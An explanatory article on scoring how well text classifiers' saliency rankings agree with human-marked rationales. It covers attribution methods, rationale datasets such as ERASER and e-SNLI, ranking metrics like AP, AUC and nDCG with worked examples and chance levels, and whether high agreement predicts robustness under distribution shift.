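# Agreement Between Model Saliency and Human Rationales as a Measure of Reasoning

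## Saliency, human rationales and distribution shift

Researchers who study text classifiers often want to know which words a model used to choose its label. One way to judge the answer is to have people mark the words that justify the same label, then score how well the two selections agree. Some research groups take a high score as a sign that the model reasons well and will keep working on unfamiliar text.

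A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Suppose one labels film reviews as positive or negative, and it gives the review "Another Spielberg film. The romance was enchanting." a probability of 0.95 for the label "positive". The software first splits the review into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In this invented example each word is one token, and the table omits the full stops.

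| Token | Another | Spielberg | film | The | romance | was | enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The tokens with a 1 form the human rationale, the evidence that a person marked for the label. The scores in the bottom row are the model's saliency, or attribution, and each estimates how much the prediction depended on that token. The token "enchanting" scores highest, followed by "romance" and "Spielberg", while "was", which the person marked as part of a phrase, ranks fifth. Agreement is how well this ranking matches the marks. Here it is good but imperfect, and it can be measured with ranking metrics such as average precision.

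### How saliency methods score tokens

Researchers compute saliency scores by applying a separate method to the model, and two methods can give different scores for the same prediction. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) gives a toy example, the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both methods give "great" by far the highest score, but they rank the other six words in opposite orders.

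Attention weights are the saliency scores that take the least computation. Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which the model updates each token's representation with a weighted average over other tokens. Researchers use those weights, usually from the last layer, as the saliency. But by the last layer, every representation includes information from its neighbours, so a large weight on "film" may reflect "enchanting". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, suggest this mixing as the likely reason why attention weights often explain predictions badly. A variant called attention rollout combines the weights of all layers.

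A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly, and adds up the products to score the token. Because the gradient reflects only tiny changes, the score can understate a word's importance. Once "enchanting" has pushed the output close to its maximum, a small change to its embedding may hardly move the output, even though the word decided the label.

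Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from an input $x'$ whose embeddings are all zero and moving in a straight line to the real input $x$, collecting gradients on the way. For output $F$ and embedding number $i$, the score is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Summed over the whole review, the scores equal the difference between the model's output on the review and its output on the zero input.

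Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output, so they need no gradients. LIME deletes random sets of tokens, records the model's prediction for each altered copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present. Each token's coefficient in that linear model is its score. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A token's score is the average change in the output when that token joins the ones already present, taken over every order in which the tokens could join. Seven tokens can join in 5,040 orders, so SHAP software usually approximates the average.

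Researchers use most of these families on current generative language models too. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran last-layer attention, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which have public weights. They also ran Value Zeroing, which blanks a token's internal representation and measures the effect. A generative model produces its answer one token at a time, so the method has to compute new scores at every step, and noise can build up. Admoni, Amir and colleagues, in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, attribute the scarcity of large-scale studies to the amount of computation required. Attention and gradient methods also require access to the model's internals, so outsiders who can reach a model only through a company's interface are limited to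 methods that change the input.

Comparing such scores with human rationales is harder than computing them. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, point out that near-synonyms such as "PC" and "computer" compete for the same place in the output, and that it is unclear which generated tokens should have a human-like explanation at all. Most work on agreement has stayed with classifiers, partly because a classifier makes a single prediction.

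### Where human rationales come from

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced rationales as a training aid, on the grounds that annotators who already have to read a document to label it can also mark the reasons for their label. Its Movie Reviews dataset builds on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The guidelines asked annotators to highlight words and phrases in positive reviews that would tell someone to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting", and those in negative reviews that would tell someone not to. One author marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting a mean of 8.55 passages in each. In a timing study, most annotators took about twice as long to label a review and mark rationales as to label it alone.

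The guidelines also told annotators that they didn't have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries, so an unmarked word may still be evidence. DeYoung and colleagues later collected exhaustive marks for the last two of the dataset's ten parts of 200 reviews each.

e-SNLI covers natural language inference, the task of deciding how a hypothesis relates to a premise. Given "A man plays guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is asleep" is a contradiction; other hypotheses follow from the premise (entailment) or are left open by it (neutral). Crowdworkers first highlighted the words essential to the relation and then wrote an explanation with them. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, lists the rules. For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise; for contradiction, at least one in each sentence; for neutral pairs, they could highlight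 only the hypothesis. So part of what a model has to match here is an annotation rule. *e-SNLI* (2018) already proposed the highlights as a standard for evaluating attention and other explanations. To use them, researchers turn each token into a 1 or a 0, as in the table above; *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes the conversion.

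The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains single sentences from film reviews. Its annotators rated the sentiment of the sentences and of the phrases inside them, but didn't highlight rationales. Researchers who need rationales derive them by a rule, as Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) do in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. Agreement on SST therefore measures how closely model saliency matches these reconstructed rationales.

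HateXplain contains social media posts rather than reviews. The posts come from Twitter and Gab, and annotators labelled them as hate speech, offensive or normal. According to *HateXplain* (2020), it was the first hate-speech benchmark with human explanations. Several people marked the evidence in each post, and because they did not always mark the same words, researchers must merge the marks. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) keeps every token that any annotator marked, whereas a majority vote would keep fewer.

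### Agreement and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately a saliency ranking reflects what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Papers usually measure plausibility by agreement with human rationales, and many use the two terms interchangeably.

The Spielberg review shows how faithfulness and agreement can differ. Suppose that nearly all the training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, and that a model has learned to rely on the name. This is a spurious correlation, a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A saliency method that gives "Spielberg" nearly the whole score is faithful to this model but agrees poorly with the person. Another method might produce exactly the scores in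 the table for the same model, which would agree closely with the person but give a false explanation of the model's prediction.

Measurements by DeYoung and colleagues support the same conclusion. They scored the same trained model with several saliency methods and compared each ranking with the human marks, using the area under the precision-recall curve. On Movie Reviews, attention agreed with the human marks better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259. But LIME was better at finding the tokens the model needed, since removing its top-ranked tokens lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's. On e-SNLI, though, LIME did better on both measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for explanations that highlight interacting spans of text.

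Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. In their thought experiment about usefulness, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which outputs to trust and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model. Since every explanation simplifies and so contains some error, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) treats its own agreement measure as a sign that users will understand an explanation, not as proof that the explanation is true.

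### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Since nobody can look up what a model relied on, researchers test it by deletion. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives its predicted label $j$ for input $x$. Let $r$ be a set of marked tokens, and $x \setminus r$ the input without them. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j .$$

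Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses when it sees only the marked tokens, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when those tokens are removed, so higher is better.

Suppose two models both give the full review 0.95, but only the first relies on the human rationale $r$, "romance was enchanting". The first model gives 0.93 to the phrase alone and 0.58 to the rest of the review, so its sufficiency is 0.02 and its comprehensiveness is 0.37. The second relies on the director's name instead. It gives 0.60 to the phrase and 0.94 to the rest, so its sufficiency is 0.35 and its comprehensiveness is 0.01.

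Here $r$ was a human rationale, and the test showed whether a model's prediction depends on it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) discusses both this use of sufficiency and the more common one, which measures a saliency method's faithfulness by taking $r$ to be the tokens the method ranks highest. The more common use requires choosing how many tokens to include. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number that people mark in the dataset or average the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

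Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, rescale both measures so that higher is better. They divide by $D$, the confidence the model loses on a blank input. They set negative values to zero. Otherwise, comprehensiveness becomes comprehensiveness$/D$ and sufficiency becomes $1 - $ sufficiency$/D$. If the model that relies on praise gives a blank review 0.50, $D$ is 0.45 and the two values become about 0.82 and 0.96.

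Deleting words can also leave a fragment such as "Another Spielberg film. The", which resembles no review in the training data. A model's response to such a fragment may reveal little about how it handled the whole review. Random rankings are a useful check, because without them a score worse than random can look like modest success. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a model on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and tested it on reviews of groceries, random rankings reached a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.27 and attention weights only 0.22.

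### Distribution shift and the claim about agreement

That grocery test is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later handles. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

The most familiar kind of distribution shift is a change of domain. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT, a widely used transformer, on SST. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.1 on new SST sentences, 87.9 on Yelp reviews of businesses and 84.3 on longer film reviews from IMDB. Performance does not always drop this much, since a model trained on the IMDB reviews scored 91.1 on IMDB and 91.0 on Yelp.

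A spurious correlation can reverse between training and test data even when the subject matter stays the same, making a shortcut misleading. If critics in the test data dislike nearly every Spielberg film, a model that treats his name as a sign of a positive review will get most of those reviews wrong.

Inserting a distracting sentence adds irrelevant text but leaves the original evidence in place. For example, adding "My brother called the popcorn awful" to a film review does not change the review's verdict on the film, but it may flip the output of a model that merely counts favourable and unfavourable words. On the original review, the same model could have ranked "enchanting" as the most important word, in full agreement with the human rationale.

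The claim at issue is that a model reasons better, and will generalise better under shifts like these, if its saliency ranks the evidence people marked highly. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) presents agreement as a measure of the "correctness of model reasoning". Sarti and colleagues write that poor agreement usually accompanies failures to generalise or biased predictions.

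An image experiment by Bang and colleagues shows why the idea is attractive. They added a coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits, with the colour revealing the digit. A model trained on these pictures reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, which fell to 46.1 per cent when the colours were random. The model's most salient point lay on the digit in only 4.8 per cent of pictures, compared with 69.9 per cent for a model trained with random colours. Low agreement revealed the shortcut even though accuracy on the original kind of data was nearly perfect. However, the researchers had added the shortcut themselves and placed it well away from the evidence a human would use. For text, earlier work had credited out-of-distribution gains to greater reliance on human-marked tokens. Ferreira and colleagues tested this explanation and concluded that such reliance does not seem to be the cause.

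## The ranking metrics and how to compute them

Most measures of agreement come from information retrieval, the study of search engines. A search engine ranks documents by how well they seem to fit a query, and researchers score the ranking by how near the top the documents that people judged relevant appear. To score saliency, they treat a text's tokens as the documents, ranked by saliency, and the tokens a person marked as the relevant ones.

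The example is a longer version of the Spielberg review: "Another long Spielberg film, but the romance was enchanting throughout." It has ten tokens, excluding punctuation, and three of them are evidence. Two models label the review positive. The table ranks the tokens by each model's saliency, with 1 for the highest score.

| Token | Another | long | Spielberg | film | but | the | romance | was | enchanting | throughout |
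|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank in model A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Rank in model B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

So the evidence stands at ranks 1, 3 and 6 in model A and at ranks 1, 2 and 10 in model B.

### Average precision and AUPRC

Precision at rank $r$ is the share of the top $r$ tokens that are evidence, and recall at rank $r$ is the share of all the evidence that the top $r$ tokens contain. Average precision (AP) is the sum of the precisions at the ranks of the evidence tokens, divided by the number of evidence tokens, $R$. With $I(r) = 1$ if the token at rank $r$ is evidence and 0 otherwise, and $C(r)$ the number of evidence tokens in the top $r$,

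$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} I(r)\,\frac{C(r)}{r}.$$

Model A's precision is 1/1 at its first evidence token, 2/3 at its second and 3/6 at its third, so its AP is 0.722. Model B's precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/10, so its AP is 0.767. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over the texts in a test set. If these two rankings came from one model on two texts, its MAP would be 0.744.

AP depends mostly on the top of the list. Sakai's lecture notes on retrieval metrics, *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, show this with a document that moves up one place. Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 raises the precision it contributes from 0.5 to 1, but moving from rank 100 to rank 99 raises it only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. Sakai also interprets AP as the expected precision for a user who reads down the list and stops at a relevant document, with each relevant document equally likely to be the stopping point.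 This user model suits web search but fits saliency less well, because a model takes in the whole review and nobody stops reading the ranking partway down.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is nearly the same measure as AP. The curve plots precision against recall as a threshold moves down through the saliency scores. The area equals AP if the curve is drawn with flat steps. Joining the points with straight lines instead gives 0.678 for model A and 0.754 for model B, so two programs can give different AUPRC values for the same ranking.

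### AUC, and why it can disagree with AP

AUC is the chance that a random evidence token ranks above a random other token. With $E$ the evidence tokens, $O$ the others, $n$ the total and $s$ the saliency scores,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{R(n-R)}\sum_{e\in E}\sum_{o\in O}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_e>s_o]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_e=s_o]\Big).$$

The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Model A ranks the evidence token higher in 17 of them and model B in 14, so their AUCs are 0.810 and 0.667. Model A therefore agrees better with the person by AUC, whereas model B does by AP.

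The two rankings differ in the positions of only two evidence tokens. Model B ranks "romance" one place higher than model A does and "was" four places lower. AUC counts every pair equally, so model B gains one correctly ordered pair and loses four. In AP, the gain near the top outweighs the loss near the bottom. Precision at the second evidence token rises from 2/3 to 1, which adds 0.111 to AP, while precision at the third falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which subtracts only 0.067. AP is therefore better for checking whether the model's few most salient words are evidence, and AUC is better for checking whether the model neglects any of the evidence.

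Real systems produce the same reversal. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition in which six teams predicted the quality of machine translations and ranked the words that lowered it. Annotators had marked the translation errors. One of the organisers' baseline systems used LIME and another used SHAP, the perturbation methods described earlier, each applied to a different quality model. On the English side of the Romanian-English translations, the SHAP system had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.63), but the LIME system had the higher AP (0.52 against 0.44).

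The organisers added AP because AUC can be misleadingly high when few tokens are evidence. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the only three that are evidence are ranked 11th, 21st and 31st by saliency. Nearly all the other tokens rank below the evidence, so AUC is 0.98. But 28 of the 31 most salient tokens are not evidence, and AP is 0.09.

### Recall at k, reciprocal rank and nDCG

Recall at $k$ is $C(k)/R$, the share of the evidence tokens that are among the $k$ most salient tokens. With $k = 3$ it is 2/3 for both models, since neither the order within the top three nor anything below rank 3 affects it. When $k = R$, as here, precision and recall are equal, and retrieval researchers call this value R-precision.

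Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first evidence token. It is 1 for both models because both rank "enchanting" first. Search researchers use it for queries that need only one right document, such as a company's home page, so it suits saliency only if finding one evidence token is enough.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives each token a gain $g$, divides the gain by a number that grows with the rank, and compares the total with that of the best possible order, whose gains are $g^*$:

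$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_r g(r)/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_r g^*(r)/\log_2(r+1)}.$$

With a gain of 1 for evidence tokens and 0 for the rest, model A has an nDCG of (1 + 0.5 + 0.356)/(1 + 0.631 + 0.5) = 0.871, and model B has 0.901. nDCG therefore ranks model B first, as AP does. Sakai advises against the original version of nDCG, which applies no discount until the rank exceeds the base of the logarithm. With base 10, any ranking of a ten-token text would score 1.

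### When people give graded scores

Human evidence can give each word a score instead of a yes-or-no label. Annotators may rate the word's importance, or researchers may use the fraction of annotators who marked it. In one sentence from the translation competition, all three annotators marked "withdrawal", two marked "Austria" and "in", and one marked "20" and "August". The official answer key used a majority vote, so "withdrawal" and "in" counted equally. Fomicheva and colleagues list this loss of detail among the limits of their evaluation.

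AP, AUC and recall need a yes-or-no human label for each token, so researchers use Spearman correlation when the human scores are graded. It converts the human scores and the saliency scores to ranks, gives tied tokens the average of the ranks they share, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Because only the order matters, the human scores and saliency scores can have different scales.

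Suppose three people marked the review. All three marked "enchanting", two marked "romance" and "was", and one marked "throughout". A majority vote would return the same three evidence tokens as before. Spearman correlation with the graded scores is 0.47 for model A and 0.31 for model B. nDCG can also use grades, with a token's gain equal to the number of people who marked it, and is 0.886 for model A and 0.913 for model B. Model A again scores higher on Spearman correlation, which gives no extra weight to the top of the ranking, while model B scores higher on nDCG, which does.

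Spearman correlation is of little use when the human labels are ones and zeros. The seven unmarked tokens are tied with each other, as are the three marked ones, so even a ranking with all the evidence on top reaches only 0.80 on this review. On any single text without ties in the saliency, Spearman also ranks models in the same order as AUC.

### Metrics that need a cut-off

Some models select words instead of scoring them, and some users want a highlighted passage instead of a ranking. Token F1 compares two sets of tokens. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and for $k$ selected tokens it equals $2C(k)/(k+R)$. To apply it to saliency scores, a researcher must first decide how many of the top tokens count as selected.

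The number of top-ranked tokens counted can determine which model scores higher. With the top two, token F1 is 0.40 for model A and 0.80 for model B. With the top three, both score 0.67. With the top six, model A scores 0.67 and model B scores 0.44.

Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 compares spans of text. For a selected span and a human span, IOU is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected span as a match if its IOU with some human span is above 0.5, and compute F1 from the matches. They consider requiring an exact match too strict, because one extra token usually doesn't change the meaning. The 0.5 threshold is still strict, however. Model A's top three tokens are "enchanting", "long" and "romance", and the human span is "romance was enchanting". Without "was", the model's selection is three separate one-word spans. "Romance"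 and "enchanting" each have an IOU of 1/3 with the human span, and "long" has an IOU of 0. IOU F1 is therefore 0, although token F1 is 0.67. Model B also gets 0. With the top six tokens, model A selects two spans, the whole human span and "long Spielberg film", so its IOU F1 is 0.67. Model B still has no match.

In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) train a separate regression model for every saliency method they test to predict what percentage of each text to select, rather than choosing one cut-off by hand. Their own method, MaRC, searches for a mask that keeps the words a classifier needs, and it favours runs of neighbouring words. On the Movie Reviews data, token F1 ranges only from 0.425 to 0.473 across MaRC and nine other saliency methods, while IOU F1 ranges from 0.036 to 0.163. MaRC scores highest on both. The order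 of the other methods depends on the metric. A Shapley-value method beats LIME on MAP, 0.439 to 0.380, but LIME is slightly ahead on token F1, 0.436 to 0.428.

### Which papers use which metrics

Much of this work follows ERASER, in which DeYoung and colleagues use AUPRC for methods that score tokens, and token F1 and IOU F1 for models that select text. They do not claim that these are the best possible metrics. The 2021 translation competition ranked teams on AUC, AP and recall at top-k, then averaged the three ranks. Ferreira and colleagues adopted the same three metrics for sentiment classifiers, and their main comparisons use AUC.

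More recently, Brinner and Zarrieß used MAP, token F1 and IOU F1 and described all three as ERASER's metrics, although ERASER reported AUPRC, not MAP. A reader comparing figures across papers has to check both the metric's name and the program that produced the figures.

### What a random ranking scores

A score of 0.45 has to be compared with the score a random ranking would get. The expected AUC of a random ranking is always 0.5, but its expected AP depends on the length of the text and the amount of evidence in it.

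The derivation is short. In a random order, each rank holds an evidence token with probability $R/n$. If rank $r$ does hold one, each of the $r-1$ tokens above it is evidence with probability $(R-1)/(n-1)$, so the expected precision there is

$$\frac{1}{r}\left[1+\frac{(r-1)(R-1)}{n-1}\right].$$

Multiplying by $R/n$, adding up over all ranks and dividing by $R$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{n}\left[H_n+\frac{(n-H_n)(R-1)}{n-1}\right],$$

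where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ is the $n$th harmonic number. For ten tokens with three of evidence, $H_{10}$ is 2.929 and the expected AP is 0.45.

Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, derived a closed-form expression for the average precision expected from a random ranking in information retrieval. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, noted that people usually take this value to be the share of relevant documents, and showed that this is only an approximation, which can be far off when the collection is small. The difference hardly matters for a search engine with millions of documents, but a ten-token review is a very small collection, and the approximation would put its chance level at 0.30.

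The other metrics have their own chance levels. A random top $k$ contains each evidence token with probability $k/n$, so expected recall is $k/n$. The chance level for nDCG is surprisingly high.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.722 | 0.767 | 0.450 |
| AUC | 0.810 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| nDCG | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.640 |
| Recall at 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.300 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 1 | 0.536 |

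A model can also score well on a single text by luck. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026) derive the expected value and variance of AP truncated at rank $k$ under random rankings. In the example, three evidence tokens can occupy ten ranks in 120 ways, and 11 of those give an AP at least as high as model A's. About one random ranking in eleven would therefore score at least as well as model A on this review, so only an average over many texts can show that a model does better than chance.

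### Comparing short and long texts

The formula matters most for comparing agreement across datasets. The share of evidence is 30 per cent in the first three rows of the table below, and the number of evidence tokens is three in the last two.

| Tokens | Evidence tokens | Share of evidence | Expected AP of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.450 |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.330 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.305 |
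| 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.009 |

An AP of 0.45 is at chance level on the ten-token text but clearly better than chance on all the others. If a model's AP falls from 0.45 on short reviews to 0.35 on long ones, its ranking may still have improved.

The effect appears in the translation competition, where annotators had marked 13 per cent of the words in the Romanian-English translations but random scores had an AP of 0.31. The sentences are short, averaging about 18 words, and the organisers scored only the 665 out of 1,000 that someone had rated less than perfect, since the others contain no marked errors. If the 13 per cent covers all 1,000 sentences, the scored sentences average about 3.5 marked words each, for which the formula also gives 0.31.

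DeYoung and colleagues estimated chance by giving the tokens random scores and averaging over ten runs.

| Dataset | Task | Mean tokens per text | AUPRC of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | findings of clinical trials | 4,761 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | sentiment | 774 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | checking claims against sources | 327 | 0.244 |
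| MultiRC | reading comprehension | 303 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | commonsense questions | 28 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | natural language inference | 16 | 0.357 |

Across the seven datasets, attention weights had their highest AUPRC on CoS-E, at 0.606, but random scores reach 0.594 there, so attention was barely better than chance at locating the evidence people marked. On Evidence Inference, attention's AUPRC was lower, at 0.506, but far above the 0.014 that random scores reach.

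One remedy is to rescale the score as (score − chance)/(1 − chance), so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect ranking stays at 1. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) uses similar chance-adjusted metrics for knowledge graphs. Negative values mean the ranking is worse than random. After rescaling, attention gets 0.03 on CoS-E and 0.50 on Evidence Inference. In the worked example, AP becomes 0.49 for model A and 0.58 for model B, and AUC becomes 0.62 for A and 0.33 for B. The adjustment makes scores on texts of different lengths easier to compare, but AP still favors model B and AUC still favors model A.

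The annotators' thoroughness also changes the chance level. Brinner and Zarrieß report that the original marks on Movie Reviews cover 7.2 per cent of the words, while the more exhaustive marks that DeYoung and colleagues collected cover 31.4 per cent. For a review of 774 tokens, the formula gives an expected AP of 0.08 with the sparse marks and 0.32 with the exhaustive ones. The 0.259 in the table lies between the two. The same model could therefore have a much higher MAP with the exhaustive marks than with the sparse ones.

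Token F1 has a similar problem. If people marked 31.4 per cent of a review, selecting every word would give a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.48. The best method in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison scored slightly lower than that, so token F1 on these reviews is weak evidence of whether a method found the right words.

### Choices that change the score

Two researchers can use the same model, saliency method and metric and still get different numbers, because several decisions come before the ranking.

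**Signed or absolute saliency.** Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can all give a token a negative score, meaning the token counted against the label. Suppose model A's scores are 0.45 for "enchanting", −0.30 for "long" and 0.25 for "romance", and that the ranks above come from absolute values. With the signs kept, "long" drops to last place and the evidence moves to ranks 1, 2 and 5. AP rises from 0.722 to 0.867, which puts model A ahead of model B. Keeping the signs seems fairer here, because the person marked only words that support the positive label, and model A correctly scored "long" as counting against it. Absolute values show which words affected the output in either direction.

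The sign of the saliency scores also has to match the annotations. In the translation competition, a higher output meant a better translation, but the annotators had marked errors, so the organisers inverted the LIME scores before ranking. Without that step, an AUC of 0.63 would have become 0.37. An AUC far below 0.5 is a reason to check the signs, though it can have other causes. For example, Ferreira and colleagues found an AUC of 0.279 on SST for attention rollout, which is computed from attention weights that are never negative.

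**Merging subwords.** People mark whole words, but most models split rarer words into pieces. If "enchanting" becomes two pieces with scores of 0.32 and 0.13, the sum is 0.45, the maximum 0.32 and the mean 0.225. With the sum or the maximum, the word stays first in model A's ranking. With the mean, it falls to third, behind "long" and "romance", and AP drops from 0.722 to 0.556. AUC drops less, from 0.810 to 0.762. Some researchers avoid this choice. One team in the translation competition kept only the score of each word's first piece, and Brinner and Zarrieß make all the pieces of a word share one mask value.

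**Ties.** Exact ties are common when a method gives many tokens a score of zero or selects words instead of scoring them. AUC gives half credit for a tied pair, but AP has no single convention. In the extreme case, a method gives all ten tokens the same score, which provides no information about where the evidence is. The AP is 0.30 if the software treats the tie as one threshold, and 0.45 on average if it breaks the tie at random. A sorting routine that leaves tied tokens in their original order gives 0.24, because the evidence comes late in this review, and one that reverses them gives 0.64.

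**Stop words.** Annotators often mark a whole phrase, so the human rationale includes words such as "was" that carry little meaning on their own. If a researcher removes "but", "the" and "was" before scoring, seven tokens remain, two of them evidence. Model B then scores a perfect 1.0 on both AP and AUC, while Model A scores 0.833 on AP and 0.90 on AUC. Model A's earlier lead in AUC came entirely from ranking "was" higher.

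**Averaging or pooling.** Researchers can compute the metric for each text and take the mean, or pool the tokens of all the texts into one long ranking. Fomicheva and colleagues average, because a saliency method's scores for one text are not necessarily comparable with its scores for another. Attention weights over a text, for example, add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.1 in a ten-token review and about 0.001 in a review of 774 tokens. A pooled ranking would put most words of the short review above most words of the long one, whether or not they are evidence. Averaging also has drawbacks. It counts a ten-token text as much as a long one and leaves out texts without marked words, for which AP is undefined. The mean also doesn't show on how many texts one method beats another. The competition's organisers planned to address this last problem with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates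 strength from pairwise wins.

**The predicted or the true label.** Most saliency methods explain the score of one label, which the researcher has to choose. The choice matters only when the prediction is wrong. If a model misclassifies a review, the human rationale supports the true label, while the prediction rests on evidence for the other one. With two labels and signed saliency, switching labels typically reverses the ranking, so model A's AUC of 0.905 with signed scores would become 0.095. Ferreira and colleagues compute gradient times input for the target label. Practice varies in the related deletion tests, where DeYoung and colleagues measure the probability of the predicted label and Brinner and Zarrieß measure that of the true label.

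The choice of which label to explain affects any claim that links agreement to accuracy. If researchers explain the predicted label, each mistake tends to lower the model's average agreement, so less accurate models will look less human-like partly for that reason. Explaining the true label removes this effect, but on misclassified texts the saliency then describes a label the model did not predict. Scoring only correctly classified texts avoids both problems, but each model is then scored on a different set of texts, with weaker models scored mostly on easier ones.

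## When agreement would be evidence of good reasoning

Concluding from a high agreement score that a model reasons well, and will keep working on unfamiliar text, takes an argument with four premises.

1. The saliency is faithful, so the tokens it ranks highly are the ones the model relies on.
2. The human rationale contains the features that determine the label.
3. Those features keep their meaning under the shift.
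4. The model combines the features correctly.

If all four hold, a model with high agreement relies on the right features, and those features lead it to the right label in the new data as they did in the old. Its accuracy should therefore hold after the shift. Low agreement doesn't show that a model's accuracy will drop, because the model may rely on a shortcut that also works in the new data.

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, similarly separate these conditions when they define human-level competence. A system must perform the task correctly, rely mostly on information that a competent speaker would find relevant, and do so consistently under shifts that would not trouble such a speaker. Consistency is a separate condition because a model could have memorised both the answers and how to find them for a limited set of examples.

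### A case where agreement picks the better model

Suppose every review in a collection has ten tokens, and half the reviews are positive. One token is either "enchanting" or "dull", and a person marks it as the evidence. The last token is either an exclamation mark, which suggests a positive review, or a full stop. The evidence word matches the label in 85 per cent of reviews, both in training and after the data shifts. The punctuation matches the label in 95 per cent of the training reviews but in only 10 per cent of reviews after the shift.

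| What the model uses | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | AUC against the human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence word only | 85% | 85% | 1.00 |
| Punctuation only | 95% | 10% | 0.44 |
| Both, with the best weights for the training data | 95% | 10% | 0.89 |

Of the first two models, the punctuation model has the higher ID accuracy, but it is wrong nine times out of ten after the shift. Choosing by agreement would select the evidence-word model, which is better. If saliency is faithful, all of the evidence-word model's saliency falls on the marked token. For the punctuation model, the punctuation ranks first and the evidence word ties with eight other tokens, so the AUC is 4/9.

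The model in the last row is closer to what ordinary training produces. If the two features err independently, the best weights are their log-odds, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the punctuation and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the word. The model follows the punctuation whenever the two disagree, so it makes the same predictions as the model that ignores the word. But it ranks the evidence second out of ten tokens, which gives it an AUC of 0.89. Its AP of 0.50 is a clearer warning that the punctuation determines its predictions.

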